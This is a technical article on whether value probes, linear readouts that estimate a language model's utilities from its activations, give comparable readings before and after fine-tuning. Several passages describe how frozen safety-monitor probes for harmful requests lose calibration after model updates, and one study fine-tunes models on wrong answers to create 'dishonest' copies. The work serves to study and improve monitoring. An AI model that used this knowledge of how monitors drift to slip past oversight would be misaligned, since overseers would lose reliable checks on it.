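# Comparing value probe readings before and after fine-tuning when the prompts and chat format are no longer the same to both models

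## What a value probe measures and how it is used to judge fine-tuning

A value probe is a formula that turns part of a language model's internal state into one number, an estimate of how much the model values what its prompt describes. To fit the formula, researchers repeatedly ask the model which of two things it would prefer, calculate a score for each thing from the answers, and look for a pattern in the internal state that predicts the scores. Once they have the pattern, they can score a prompt without asking the model to choose.

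In this work, "value" and "prefer" refer only to regularities in what a model chooses. The method works the same whether or not the model feels anything about its choices.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, can change those regularities, by design or as a side effect. Comparing a value probe's readings on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning seems an easy way to check whether they changed. The *original model* and the *fine-tuned model* are the same network before and after this training. How useful the comparison is depends on where the probe, the prompts and the training data came from.

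### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and a token's *activation* at a given layer is the total at that layer. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google with 27 billion parameters, has 62 layers, and each activation is a list of 5,376 numbers.

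Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only activations at or after the last token of a message can depend on the whole message. A probe meant to score a whole message therefore usually reads a token at the end of the message or just after it.

### What the model receives: the chat template

Markup immediately follows each message to a chat model, because software wraps every message in a *chat template* that marks who speaks and where each turn stops. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train chat models, describes a common design. In that design, the message "You receive a kayak." reaches the model as a special token that opens a turn, the word "user", a line break, the message itself, a special token that closes the turn and another line break. The opening token then appears again, followed by the word "assistant"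 and a last line break. The model continues the text from there, and that continuation is its reply.

The template therefore adds about eight tokens to a message of five or six. If the developer supplies a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not write), it gets its own turn at the start. Templates differ between model families. Some have a separate marker for each role. Gemma-3-27B has no system role, so the developer's instructions go in the user's message.

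The template tokens are the same in every prompt, but attention carries the content of the message into the activations on the tokens that follow it, so those activations differ from prompt to prompt. This makes the token that closes the user's turn a convenient place to read the model's representation of the whole message.

### From choices to utilities

The procedure for turning choices into scores comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, which they call outcomes, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by a tenth, or the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. In each question, the model sees two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B and presented as observations about the state of the world. It is told to choose which implied state it would prefer and to answer with only the letter.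 The *elicitation format* is everything in the prompt except the two outcomes: the wording of the question, the labels, the answer instruction, any system prompt and the chat template.

A single answer is not much use, partly because models tend to favour one letter. In the conference version of the study, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question twenty times, ten in each order of the outcomes, and took the share of answers that favoured each outcome. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o choosing between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" in both orders, so each option got half the answers. When the sum was $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it chose the car in both. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when the format forbids a tie, and they point out that utilities fitted to the averaged answers predict other choices markedly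 better. The same pattern would appear if the model simply had a habit of answering "A" unless one option was clearly better. The difference hardly matters for the scores, since averaging gives 50% in both cases.

The *utility* of an outcome is the score that best accounts for these shares. Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of an outcome o varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ(o) with variance σ²(o), following a bell curve. The model picks x over y whenever the draw for x comes out higher, which happens with probability

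P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve: Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) about 0.84. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kayak has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a ceramic coffee mug has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.6. The denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. So the predicted probability is Φ(0.6), about 0.73, and the kayak should win 14 or 15 of twenty questions. If fine-tuning brought the kayak's mean down to 0.5, the prediction would fall to an even split.

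Fitting searches for the means and variances that make the observed choices most probable. It needs only some of the possible pairs. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, of which Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965, favouring pairs whose scores were still close together and outcomes that had rarely come up. They then tested the fitted utilities on pairs not used in the fit. The utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o and 50.3% of the time for a simulated model that answers at random.

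The formula does not set a unique scale, because adding 5 to every mean, or doubling every mean and standard deviation, leaves all predictions unchanged. If a kayak scores 1.1 in one fit and 1.6 in another, the higher score does not necessarily mean that it is valued more. A comparison between two models has to use each outcome's position relative to the others, or first put both sets of scores on a common scale.

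A subtler obstacle is that a model's beliefs can affect its scores. An outcome describes a change from a starting state that the prompt doesn't specify, and Mazeika and colleagues warn that different models may assume different starting states. A model that believes cancer is already cured could give a low score to the news that cancer has been cured. They saw little distortion of this kind in practice. The risk seems larger when fine-tuning data teach new facts, because a utility could then shift even if the model's values stayed the same.

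### From utilities to a probe

A value probe predicts the utility from the activation. Write h for the activation that an item produces at a chosen layer and token. The probe consists of a vector of weights w, as long as h, and a constant b, and its *reading* is

ŝ = w·h + b

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, with three entries instead of 5,376, an activation of (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), weights of (0.3, 0.4, −0.2) and b = 0.1 give 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

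Researchers find w and b by ridge regression. Given items with activations hᵢ and fitted utilities sᵢ, the regression picks the w and b that minimise

Σ (sᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The sum penalises wrong predictions and the second term penalises large weights, where α sets the strength of the second penalty. An activation usually has more entries than there are training items, so without the second term many different weight vectors would fit those items perfectly, and most of them would do badly on new items.

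Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes of this general kind. They fed the model one outcome at a time and trained the probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In small models, the probes predicted choices barely better than chance. In large models, they did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's answers, which suggests that larger models, at least, contain something close to a utility that a probe can read.

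In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of building such a probe. They asked the model to choose which of two tasks to carry out. The 6,000 tasks came from five public sources: real user messages to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests that models typically refuse, and prompts that set two values against each other. They randomized the order of each pair so that position did not systematically favor any task. From the choices of Gemma-3-27B they fitted a utility for each task, then recorded the activation at layer 32, about halfway through the model, on the end-of-turn token that closes the user's message. They trained the ridge probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to choose α, and kept the last 1,000 for testing.

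On held-out tasks, the probe's readings correlated with the utilities at r ≈ 0.867, which means they accounted for about 75% of the variance in the utilities. The correlation fell only to 0.834 when the test tasks came from a topic absent from the probe's training data. The choice of α made little difference.

A high correlation does not show what the probe detects. Models prefer some kinds of task to others, so a probe that only recognised mathematics, fiction and harmful requests would already predict a good deal. Gilg and colleagues checked for this by training a second probe on the output of a separate text encoder, a model that turns text into vectors describing its content. The probe on Gemma's own activations did better, and by a wider margin on unseen topics. However, probes on Gemma's layer 2, where the model has barely processed the text, still reached a correlation of about 0.6,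 so readings probably depend in large part on what the text is about.

Changing the model's preferences while keeping the task the same gives better evidence that the probe tracks evaluation. When Gilg and colleagues put a sentence such as "you adore cheese" before a task about cheese, the probe reading changed. Across many such sentences and tasks, these changes correlated with changes in the model's choices (r ≈ 0.95). They also added the probe's direction w to the layer 23 activations for one task's tokens and subtracted it from those for the other task's tokens. Depending on the sign, the chance that Gemma picked the favoured task ranged from about 1% to about 99%.

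Other results make w look less important to choice. Deleting that direction from the activations left 98 to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, so the model can apparently choose without it. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a much larger model from Alibaba, the probe predicted utilities even better (r ≈ 0.943), but pushing the activations along its direction hardly changed the choices. The safest description of a value probe is a good correlate of what drives choice, in the model and on the kind of text the probe was trained on. All the results in the last two paragraphs also come from models with fixed weights, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights.

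### How fine-tuning works

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer collects prompts with the replies a model ought to give, puts each pair into the chat template, and trains the model to predict the reply token by token. Lambert notes that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is the same as in the original training on raw text. Fine-tuning uses different data, smaller training steps, and usually *loss masking*, which leaves the error on the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions.

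A prompt still affects training when it is masked from the loss. The model attends to the prompt's activations when it predicts the reply, so reducing the error on the reply generally changes the weights that compute those activations. The same is true of the template tokens, so a fine-tuned model may process them differently from the original model.

Many fine-tuning runs train only a small addition to the network. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 5,376 by 5,376 matrix and an inner dimension of 16, the correction has 172,032 numbers to learn, compared with 28.9 million in W. After training, a developer can add BA to W permanently and have an ordinary model again. Despite its few trained numbers, the correction can still have a large effect on activations because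 it acts on every token of every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the training data.

### A fine-tuning run that aims at utilities

Mazeika and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to change its utilities, and that run shows how closely training data can resemble probe prompts. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to adopt the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to deliberate on public questions.

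For each forced-choice question, a larger Llama model simulated six Americans, one at a time. Each one's age, occupation, income and home state were drawn from census data, and party affiliation was assigned at random. Each simulated citizen voted for one of the two outcomes, and the share of votes for the outcome labelled A became the target p. If four of the six preferred A, p was 0.67.

The training prompt was the forced-choice question itself, and the training signal fell on a single token, the letter of the answer:

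loss = −p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the model gives to the two letters. The loss is lowest when P(A) equals p, so training pushes the model toward answering "A" two times in three rather than always siding with the majority. In this example, the loss is 0.69 when the two letters are equally likely and falls to 0.64 at the target.

A second term in the objective was meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. It penalised the model when its activations, at any layer, differed from the original model's on a set of general instructions and replies. Because the term covered only that text, it did not directly constrain the activations that the outcomes produce, which a value probe would read.

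The data had 12,746 questions about 373 outcomes. The model was trained on 10,196 of them, in two passes, and tested on the other 2,550. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on the forced-choice test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Mazeika and colleagues also measured how often the model's free-text answers named the option to which it gave the highest utility. This fell from 36.6% to 30.0%, which they take as a sign that the model still used its utilities. They describe the results overall as "evidence of significant generalization".

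The data were split into training and test sets by question, so the same 373 outcomes appeared in both. Mazeika and colleagues do not report holding any outcome or question wording out of training. On average, each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions and 14 test questions. A typical test question therefore paired two descriptions that had each appeared dozens of times in training, and it used the same format as every training example. The rise in the test score to 90.6% is good evidence that the model generalized the assembly's preferences to new pairings. It is little evidence of how the model would treat outcomes that were not in training, or familiar outcomes in a different kind of question.

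### The comparison at issue

Mazeika and colleagues judged the fine-tuned model by its answers. A researcher with a value probe could try to measure the model's values from its internal activations instead. To test whether training raised the value that the model places on less poverty in the world, the researcher fits a probe on the original model and writes prompts, some about poverty and some about other things, each wrapped in the chat template. Both models then process the prompts, and the researcher takes a reading from each at the same layer and the same token. An average rise of 0.4 in the poverty readings would suggest, but not prove, that training raised this value.

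Fine-tuning doesn't change the shape of the network, so an activation at layer 20 has as many entries after training as before, and the probe's arithmetic still works. The researcher can apply the original w and b unchanged to the fine-tuned model (a *frozen probe*) or train a new probe for each model on that model's own choices (a *refitted probe*). Gilg and colleagues have used frozen probes on models fine-tuned to take on various characters.

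With either kind, inferring from a higher reading that the value rose assumes that the prompts are the same input to both models. The prompts are the same strings of tokens, but if the list contains outcomes from the assembly's training set, the fine-tuned model has seen each of them in about 55 questions, twice over, and has answered with a single letter after the end of a user's turn more than 20,000 times. The original model has had none of this training, and the activations the probe reads may differ for that reason alone.

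## Working out what a change in the reading consists of

Suppose a frozen probe returns 0.8 for "Global poverty falls by a tenth" in the original model and 2.8 in the fine-tuned model. The formula is the same both times, so the whole rise of 2.0 comes from the activation. Let h₀(x) be the original model's activation on a prompt x, and h₁(x) the fine-tuned model's activation at the same layer and token. The change in the reading is

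Δ(x) = (w·h₁(x) + b) − (w·h₀(x) + b) = w·(h₁(x) − h₀(x))

The constant b cancels, and the weights w reduce the difference between the activations to one number. Writing the same quantity another way shows how much this reduction throws away:

Δ(x) = ‖w‖ × ‖h₁(x) − h₀(x)‖ × cos θ

The double bars mean the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the activation difference and w. If these two vectors are at right angles, cos θ is zero and the reading doesn't change, however much the activation has changed. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two arbitrary directions are almost always close to right angles, so most of what fine-tuning does to an activation doesn't affect the reading.

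A difference with a small cosine to the probe's direction can still change the reading if it is long. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained LoRA adapters on Mistral-7B and followed a probe that detects harmful requests. The average activation on harmless prompts moved by 16.1 units after 400 steps on general instructions, with a cosine of −0.003 to the probe's direction, and by 25.1 units after 400 steps on safety data, with a cosine of 0.046. Both shifts were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, but multiplying length by cosine gives a shift along it of about −0.05 for the general data and 1.2 for the safety data. Safety training therefore moved the readings of harmless prompts more than twenty times as far.

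### Four possible sources

It helps to think of the change as a sum:

Δ(x) = fingerprint + familiarity + template + value

The table splits the rise of 2.0 this way for the poverty prompt, assuming the prompt appeared in the fine-tuning data. All the numbers are invented.

| Part | Where it appears | Size here |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint: the change that any fine-tuning run leaves, whatever its data teach | Every prompt | 0.5 |
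| Familiarity: the effect of a text being more expected than before | Prompts from the training data, and perhaps close relatives | 0.6 |
| Template: the effect of processing the chat template differently | Prompts in the affected chat format | 0.4 |
| Value: the effect of valuing the outcome differently | Prompts about outcomes the model has revalued | 0.5 |

Only the last 0.5 is a change in values, so a researcher who attributes the whole 2.0 to values overstates that change by a factor of four.

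Adding the parts assumes that each cause contributes its own vector to the activation difference. The probe is linear, so if the difference is the sum of four vectors, the change in the reading is the sum of four numbers. But the layers below the probe are not linear, so the causes may not contribute separately. For example, familiarity might add 0.6 to the reading in the chat format used for training but only 0.1 in plain text. Neither familiarity nor the template would then have a fixed effect, and the sum would be at best an approximation. The assumption can be tested, at least in part, because it implies that changing one factor moves the reading by the same amount whatever the other factors are.

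Some of the value part may also be common to all prompts, although the table does not put it there. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which a model generalizes surprisingly far beyond its fine-tuning data. In many of them, LoRA training had essentially added the same vector to the activations for every prompt, and this vector pushed the model toward a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same kind of generalization. If a fine-tuning run teaches values in this way, subtracting everything common to all prompts will also remove some of the change in values.

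### What fine-tuning leaves on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues looked directly for a change common to all inputs. They took 33 models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, such as treating false claims about baking as true or giving bad medical advice. They ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through each model and its original. They then recorded the activations halfway through the network on the first five tokens and averaged the differences between the two models at each position.

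The averages nevertheless revealed the training topic. To decode one, Minder and colleagues inserted it into the model's activations on a short, meaningless prompt and looked at the tokens with the highest next-token probabilities. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top twenty tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the two models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with fifty questions.

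Minder and colleagues also checked whether the shared component affects the models' predictions. In three small models, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activation along the average difference with the original model's value. All three then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. They take this as a sign of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, for example, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time.

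If so, less uniform training data should weaken the effect, and it did. Adding 4,000 pieces of ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged better than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic and little else. The models also absorbed the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest admixture had already brought the traces down to baseline. Broad fine-tuning, such as turning a base model into a chat model, left little or no trace. The citizens' assembly run looks more like the narrow cases, because every example is the same kind of question.

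It is unclear how much these traces change a value probe's reading. They generally carried less information at later positions, and a value probe usually reads near the end of the prompt. Minder and colleagues also didn't measure this effect, which depends on the angle between the trace and w.

One of their models was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developers had given a preference for cats by training it on sequences of numbers. Decoding its average activation difference on unrelated text put "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" among the ten most likely tokens. So in this model, the component common to all prompts reflects the preference that the training instilled, which is roughly what the work of Wang and colleagues would lead one to expect.

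### Telling apart two models trained on random data

A fingerprint in the strict sense should appear even when there is nothing in particular to learn from the data. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested this as a control in a study of dishonesty. For each of five base models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and another on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes then distinguished the "honest" copy's activations from the "dishonest" copy's with an AUC of at least 0.9997 in all five models. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.

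For the control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and trained a probe to tell the two copies apart. The probe reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onward in all five models. The result held after Zolfaghari corrected an early version of the test, which had near-identical activations in both the training and the test data. So a near-perfect AUC for telling two fine-tuned models apart is not evidence that the models learned different things from their data.

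The control provides less evidence about a fingerprint that every run shares. Both copies had been fine-tuned, so a change that all runs leave would be present in both, and the probe must have separated them using something specific to each run. This matters for anyone who hopes to measure the fingerprint once and subtract it everywhere, or to estimate it from a single placebo fine-tune.

The fingerprint and honesty directions overlapped only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.016 to 0.048. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.038, about three times the value Shire and Kim calculate for random directions in a space of the same size. Removing the fingerprint direction raised the honesty probe's prediction error by 4% to 23%. Even a cosine this small can be enough to move readings, as the Mistral adapters show.

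Two of Zolfaghari's other results are hard to reconcile. Honesty probes trained on TruthfulQA still had an AUC of at least 0.993 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, in four of the five models, and 0.913 in the smallest, Pythia-1.4B. But when Zolfaghari reworded held-out TruthfulQA questions by swapping words, restructuring sentences or translating them into another language and back, AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in every model. Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depend heavily on the surface phrasing of the training questions, but such probes should also do badly on MMLU, which is phrased quite differently.

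The fact that the activations come from two different models also fails to explain the results, at least on its own. A probe could succeed on any text by detecting which model had processed it, without detecting anything about honesty. That would account for the good result on MMLU. But rewording a question does not change which model processes it, so the probe should also have done well on reworded questions, and it did not.

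According to Zolfaghari's paper, the adapters in the rewording test may have had a different configuration from those in the main experiment, because the original computing environment was lost. If fingerprints are specific to a run, there is no reason to expect a probe that learned to recognize one pair of adapters to work on another, whatever the wording. The fall in AUC to 0.52–0.59 might then come from the change of adapters. If AUC is also near 0.55 when the original questions are run through the adapters from the rewording test, rewording is not the cause. Until someone runs this check, the fall is weak evidence about sensitivity to wording. The control with random subsets does not depend on the rewording result.

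### Why the order of readings can survive when their levels do not

Frozen probes can still be useful. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. These were the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples, a far heavier intervention than a typical LoRA run. The test prompts came from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, so that "kill" can refer to a person or to a Python process.

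Tsatsos measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and found that it rotated by 17° to 35° between the base model and its successor. Yet the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another benchmark.

Geometry explains part of this. If the direction turns 30° away from the probe, the probe still captures 87% of the distance between the two groups, because the cosine of 30° is 0.87. It can keep more than that because rotation into directions perpendicular to w doesn't affect the reading. Based on the angles in the reasoning models, the probes should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation, but they kept 88% to 98%.

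The rest of the explanation is that AUC depends only on the order of the readings. Adding 0.9 to every reading or multiplying every reading by 1.5 leaves it unchanged. Tsatsos's results suggest that the levels did move. With the cut-off for "unsafe" at zero, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding but benign prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the reasoning models.

Shire and Kim measured this more directly. They set a cut-off at which a probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both fixed while the model changed. Between Mistral-7B and its chat version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. Between two versions of the chat model, the readings moved the other way, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUC again barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. In all 18 of their main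 comparisons, AUC moved by less than 0.006.

They also tested what kind of change in the readings would explain the errors. Adjusting for the new average of the harmless readings predicted the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of 63 tests. Adjusting for the new spread as well raised that share to 90.5%. So fine-tuning can stretch or compress the readings as well as shift them.

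Whether this matters to a value comparison depends on whether the claim is about the order of the readings or their levels. "The model still ranks less poverty above a kayak" is about order. "The reading for less poverty rose by 0.4" is about levels, and so is the claim that a task's reading went from negative to positive. Claims about levels are unreliable here even without fine-tuning, because utilities have no natural zero and a uniform rise in the readings doesn't correspond to any change in what the model would choose.

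Comparing the order of prompts can also mislead, because only some of the unwanted parts are uniform. In the running example, the fingerprint and the template add 0.9 to every prompt in the trained format, which leaves the order unchanged, but familiarity adds 0.6 to trained prompts only. Suppose a prompt about a kayak, absent from the training data, starts at 1.2, above the poverty prompt at 0.8. After fine-tuning, the kayak prompt reads 2.1 and the poverty prompt 2.8, so their order has reversed. It would have reversed even without any change in values, because the poverty prompt would still have read 2.3.

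The order of the readings also isn't always preserved as well as it was for Tsatsos. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, applied frozen probes to two chat models after various updates. LoRA fine-tuning lowered AUC by a median of 0.037. The drop was at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and the AUC ended up below 0.70 in 14%. Compressing the model's weights did almost no harm.

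The damage varied greatly with what the probe was for. Across all updates, AUC dropped by 0.05 or more in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes trained on XSTest. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so the choice of prompts may explain some of the good results. However, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 for XSTest probes after training Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful requests. Format also differed, since Duan read the last token of prompts in the chat template while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of plain text. A template effect could therefore have contributed only to Duan's losses.

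All these probes sort prompts into two classes. A value probe has to rank hundreds of outcomes, often with small gaps between them, which is harder, so it may well be more fragile.

### What a refitted probe fixes and what it hides

When a frozen probe fails, the model may have lost the information, or it may now encode it differently. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which suggests that most of the information was still there. Refitting recovered less in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half the loss.

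A refitted value probe has its own w and b, so the change in the reading has extra terms:

ŝ₁ − ŝ₀ = w₀·(h₁ − h₀) + (w₁ − w₀)·h₁ + (b₁ − b₀)

Here w₀ and b₀ belong to the original model's probe, and w₁ and b₁ to the fine-tuned model's. The term w₀·(h₁ − h₀) is the change that the frozen probe would show. The other terms come from the change of probe, and they can cancel much of the unwanted change. For instance, if the fingerprint adds 0.5 to every reading, the regression fits a lower b₁ to offset it. A refitted probe can also follow a direction that has rotated. However, the two probes' readings are on different scales, which the researcher has to reconcile before subtracting.

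A subtler problem is that a refitted probe learns from the fine-tuned model's answers, so anything that changed those answers also affects the readings, including habits specific to one kind of question. The citizens' assembly run trained a model to answer forced-choice questions in a particular way. A probe refitted on its answers to such questions would largely reproduce what the training taught and add little independent evidence about the model's values. A frozen probe is more informative because its readings can differ from the answers, but when they do, the researcher has to find out which is misleading.

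Both the frozen and the refitted probe are therefore worth using, with a check of how well each predicts the fine-tuned model's choices among outcomes that neither was trained on. If the frozen probe does nearly as well as the refitted one, its direction still tracks preference, although its levels may have shifted. If only the refitted probe does well, a change in the frozen reading means little. Comparing the two probes' weight vectors is a poor substitute for this check. Tsatsos found cosines of only 0.67 to 0.77 between the base models' probes and probes trained on the reasoning models, even though the base models' probes still worked, and warns that two such probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree.

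Duan proposes keeping the frozen probe by running the same unlabelled prompts through both models, learning a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applying the probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 degraded cases that Duan tested, but it restores the order of the readings better than their levels. When Shire and Kim tried a version based on ridge regression in 27 comparisons, the false-alarm rate remained off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all of them. The map also learns to undo whatever changed systematically on the prompts used to fit it, so if those include the target prompts, it may erase the change in values that the researcher wants to measure.

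### The same directions, active on different text

A frozen probe also relies on the direction w keeping its meaning. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) examined this with sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one recognizable concept. Dictionaries trained on six base models described the corresponding chat models' activations 7% to 9% less well. Most of that drop came from switching from web text to conversations, and only 2 to 3 points came from switching the model.

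The old features were still adequate, but they had become active in different places. Galichin and colleagues picked out the tokens on which the two models' activations differed most, between 13% and 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both, even though the text was identical. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning largely keeps a model's existing concepts but changes when the model uses them.

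Overall similarity between activations is a poor guide to how much of this has happened. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The cosine between old and new activations never fell below 0.96, but the cosine between their feature descriptions fell as low as 0.557. Even a cosine of 0.96 allows a sizeable change, since two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by 28% of their length.

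Drift can change a value reading even when the model's values stay the same. The probe gives weight to a feature because that feature tended to go with high or low utility in the original model. Suppose w gives negative weight to a feature for dangerous content, and fine-tuning makes that feature active on prompts about poverty. The readings on those prompts will fall, even if the model is as inclined to choose less poverty as it was before.

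Galichin and colleagues' main example of drift is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They ranked features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, and only 5 of the top 64 were the same in the base and chat models. Removing a direction built from the chat model's top 64 features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, so these features help control refusal. However, Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the last token of its template, and the base model, which has no template, at a line break after the instruction. Some of the difference they attribute to fine-tuning may come from the format.

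## Finding out which prompts fine-tuning has made familiar

In the invented example, familiarity contributed 0.6 of the 2.0-point rise on the poverty prompt. In a real run, the researcher doesn't know that figure and has to find out which prompts became more expected, by how much, and whether their readings changed accordingly. The researcher can start by counting how often each prompt occurs in the fine-tuning data, but the count is a surprisingly poor predictor of how strongly the model retains a text.

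### Why an answer-only loss still changes the prompt

For a prompt x and answer tokens y₁ to y_T, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, write the answer-only loss as

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The chain rule shows how training on this loss reaches the prompt's activations. For weights θ in one of the lower layers,

∂loss/∂θ = Σⱼ (∂loss/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂θ)

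Here hⱼ is the activation that θ helps to compute at token j, and the sum includes both prompt and answer tokens. For a prompt token, the first factor is zero only if a small change in its activation would not affect the answer's loss. In the citizens' assembly run, the loss was computed on a single letter, but the model could not predict that letter well without attending to the two outcomes. The updates therefore changed the activations on the words of the outcomes in ways that made the assembly's letter more probable.

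This loss doesn't directly train the model to predict the prompt, but the model can get better at predicting it as a side effect. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B to write follow-up plans from German hospital letters. Personal names appeared in the letters but never in the target plans, yet the fine-tuned model gave the names' tokens higher probabilities than the original did. This is weak evidence of the side effect at best. Szep and colleagues don't state whether the loss skipped the letters, and if it included them, the result is unsurprising. The model may also have learned what names in such letters generally look like, rather than these particular names.

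Fine-tuning ties an answer to a prompt less firmly when the prompt already contains the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted made-up customer records in a fine-tuning set, each with a four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. In some runs the prompt showed the code, and in others a redaction mark replaced it. Afterwards they hid the code and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them. When training had redacted the code, GPT-OSS-20B typically ranked the right one first after 16 appearances. When the code had been visible, the model learned to copy it from the prompt, and the right code ranked no better than about 4,350th after 64 appearances, close to the 5,000th expected by chance.

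A forced-choice question about values resembles the redacted case because it doesn't indicate which letter the assembly favoured. Training has to link the answer to the outcomes themselves, and each outcome appeared dozens of times in the assembly run.

The number of times a text appears in training is still a poor measure of how familiar it becomes. In Qwen3-1.7B, codes that appeared eight times typically ranked about 1,040th if they appeared in the first fifth of training and about 90th if they appeared in the last fifth. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared four times rose from about 970th to first when the training set also contained codes that were repeated more or fewer times. Szep and colleagues found that the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they could extract it.

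### Degrees of exposure

A prompt can be close to the training data in several ways. In the table, the assembly's forced-choice question is the trained form and "Global poverty falls by a tenth" is a trained outcome.

| Degree of exposure | Example |
|---|---|
| Verbatim | The poverty outcome, word for word, in the trained question |
| Same item in new wording | "One in ten of the world's poor escapes poverty" |
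| New item in the trained question form | A kayak, absent from training, as an option in the trained question |
| Same topic | "More families can afford school meals", in a different question form |
| Unrelated | A sentence about a river freezing, with no question |

The order is only a rough guide, because a prompt's wording, item and question form can vary separately. The assembly run's test questions, for example, were new only in how they paired the outcomes. It is also unclear in advance whether a new outcome in the trained form will be more familiar than a trained outcome in new words.

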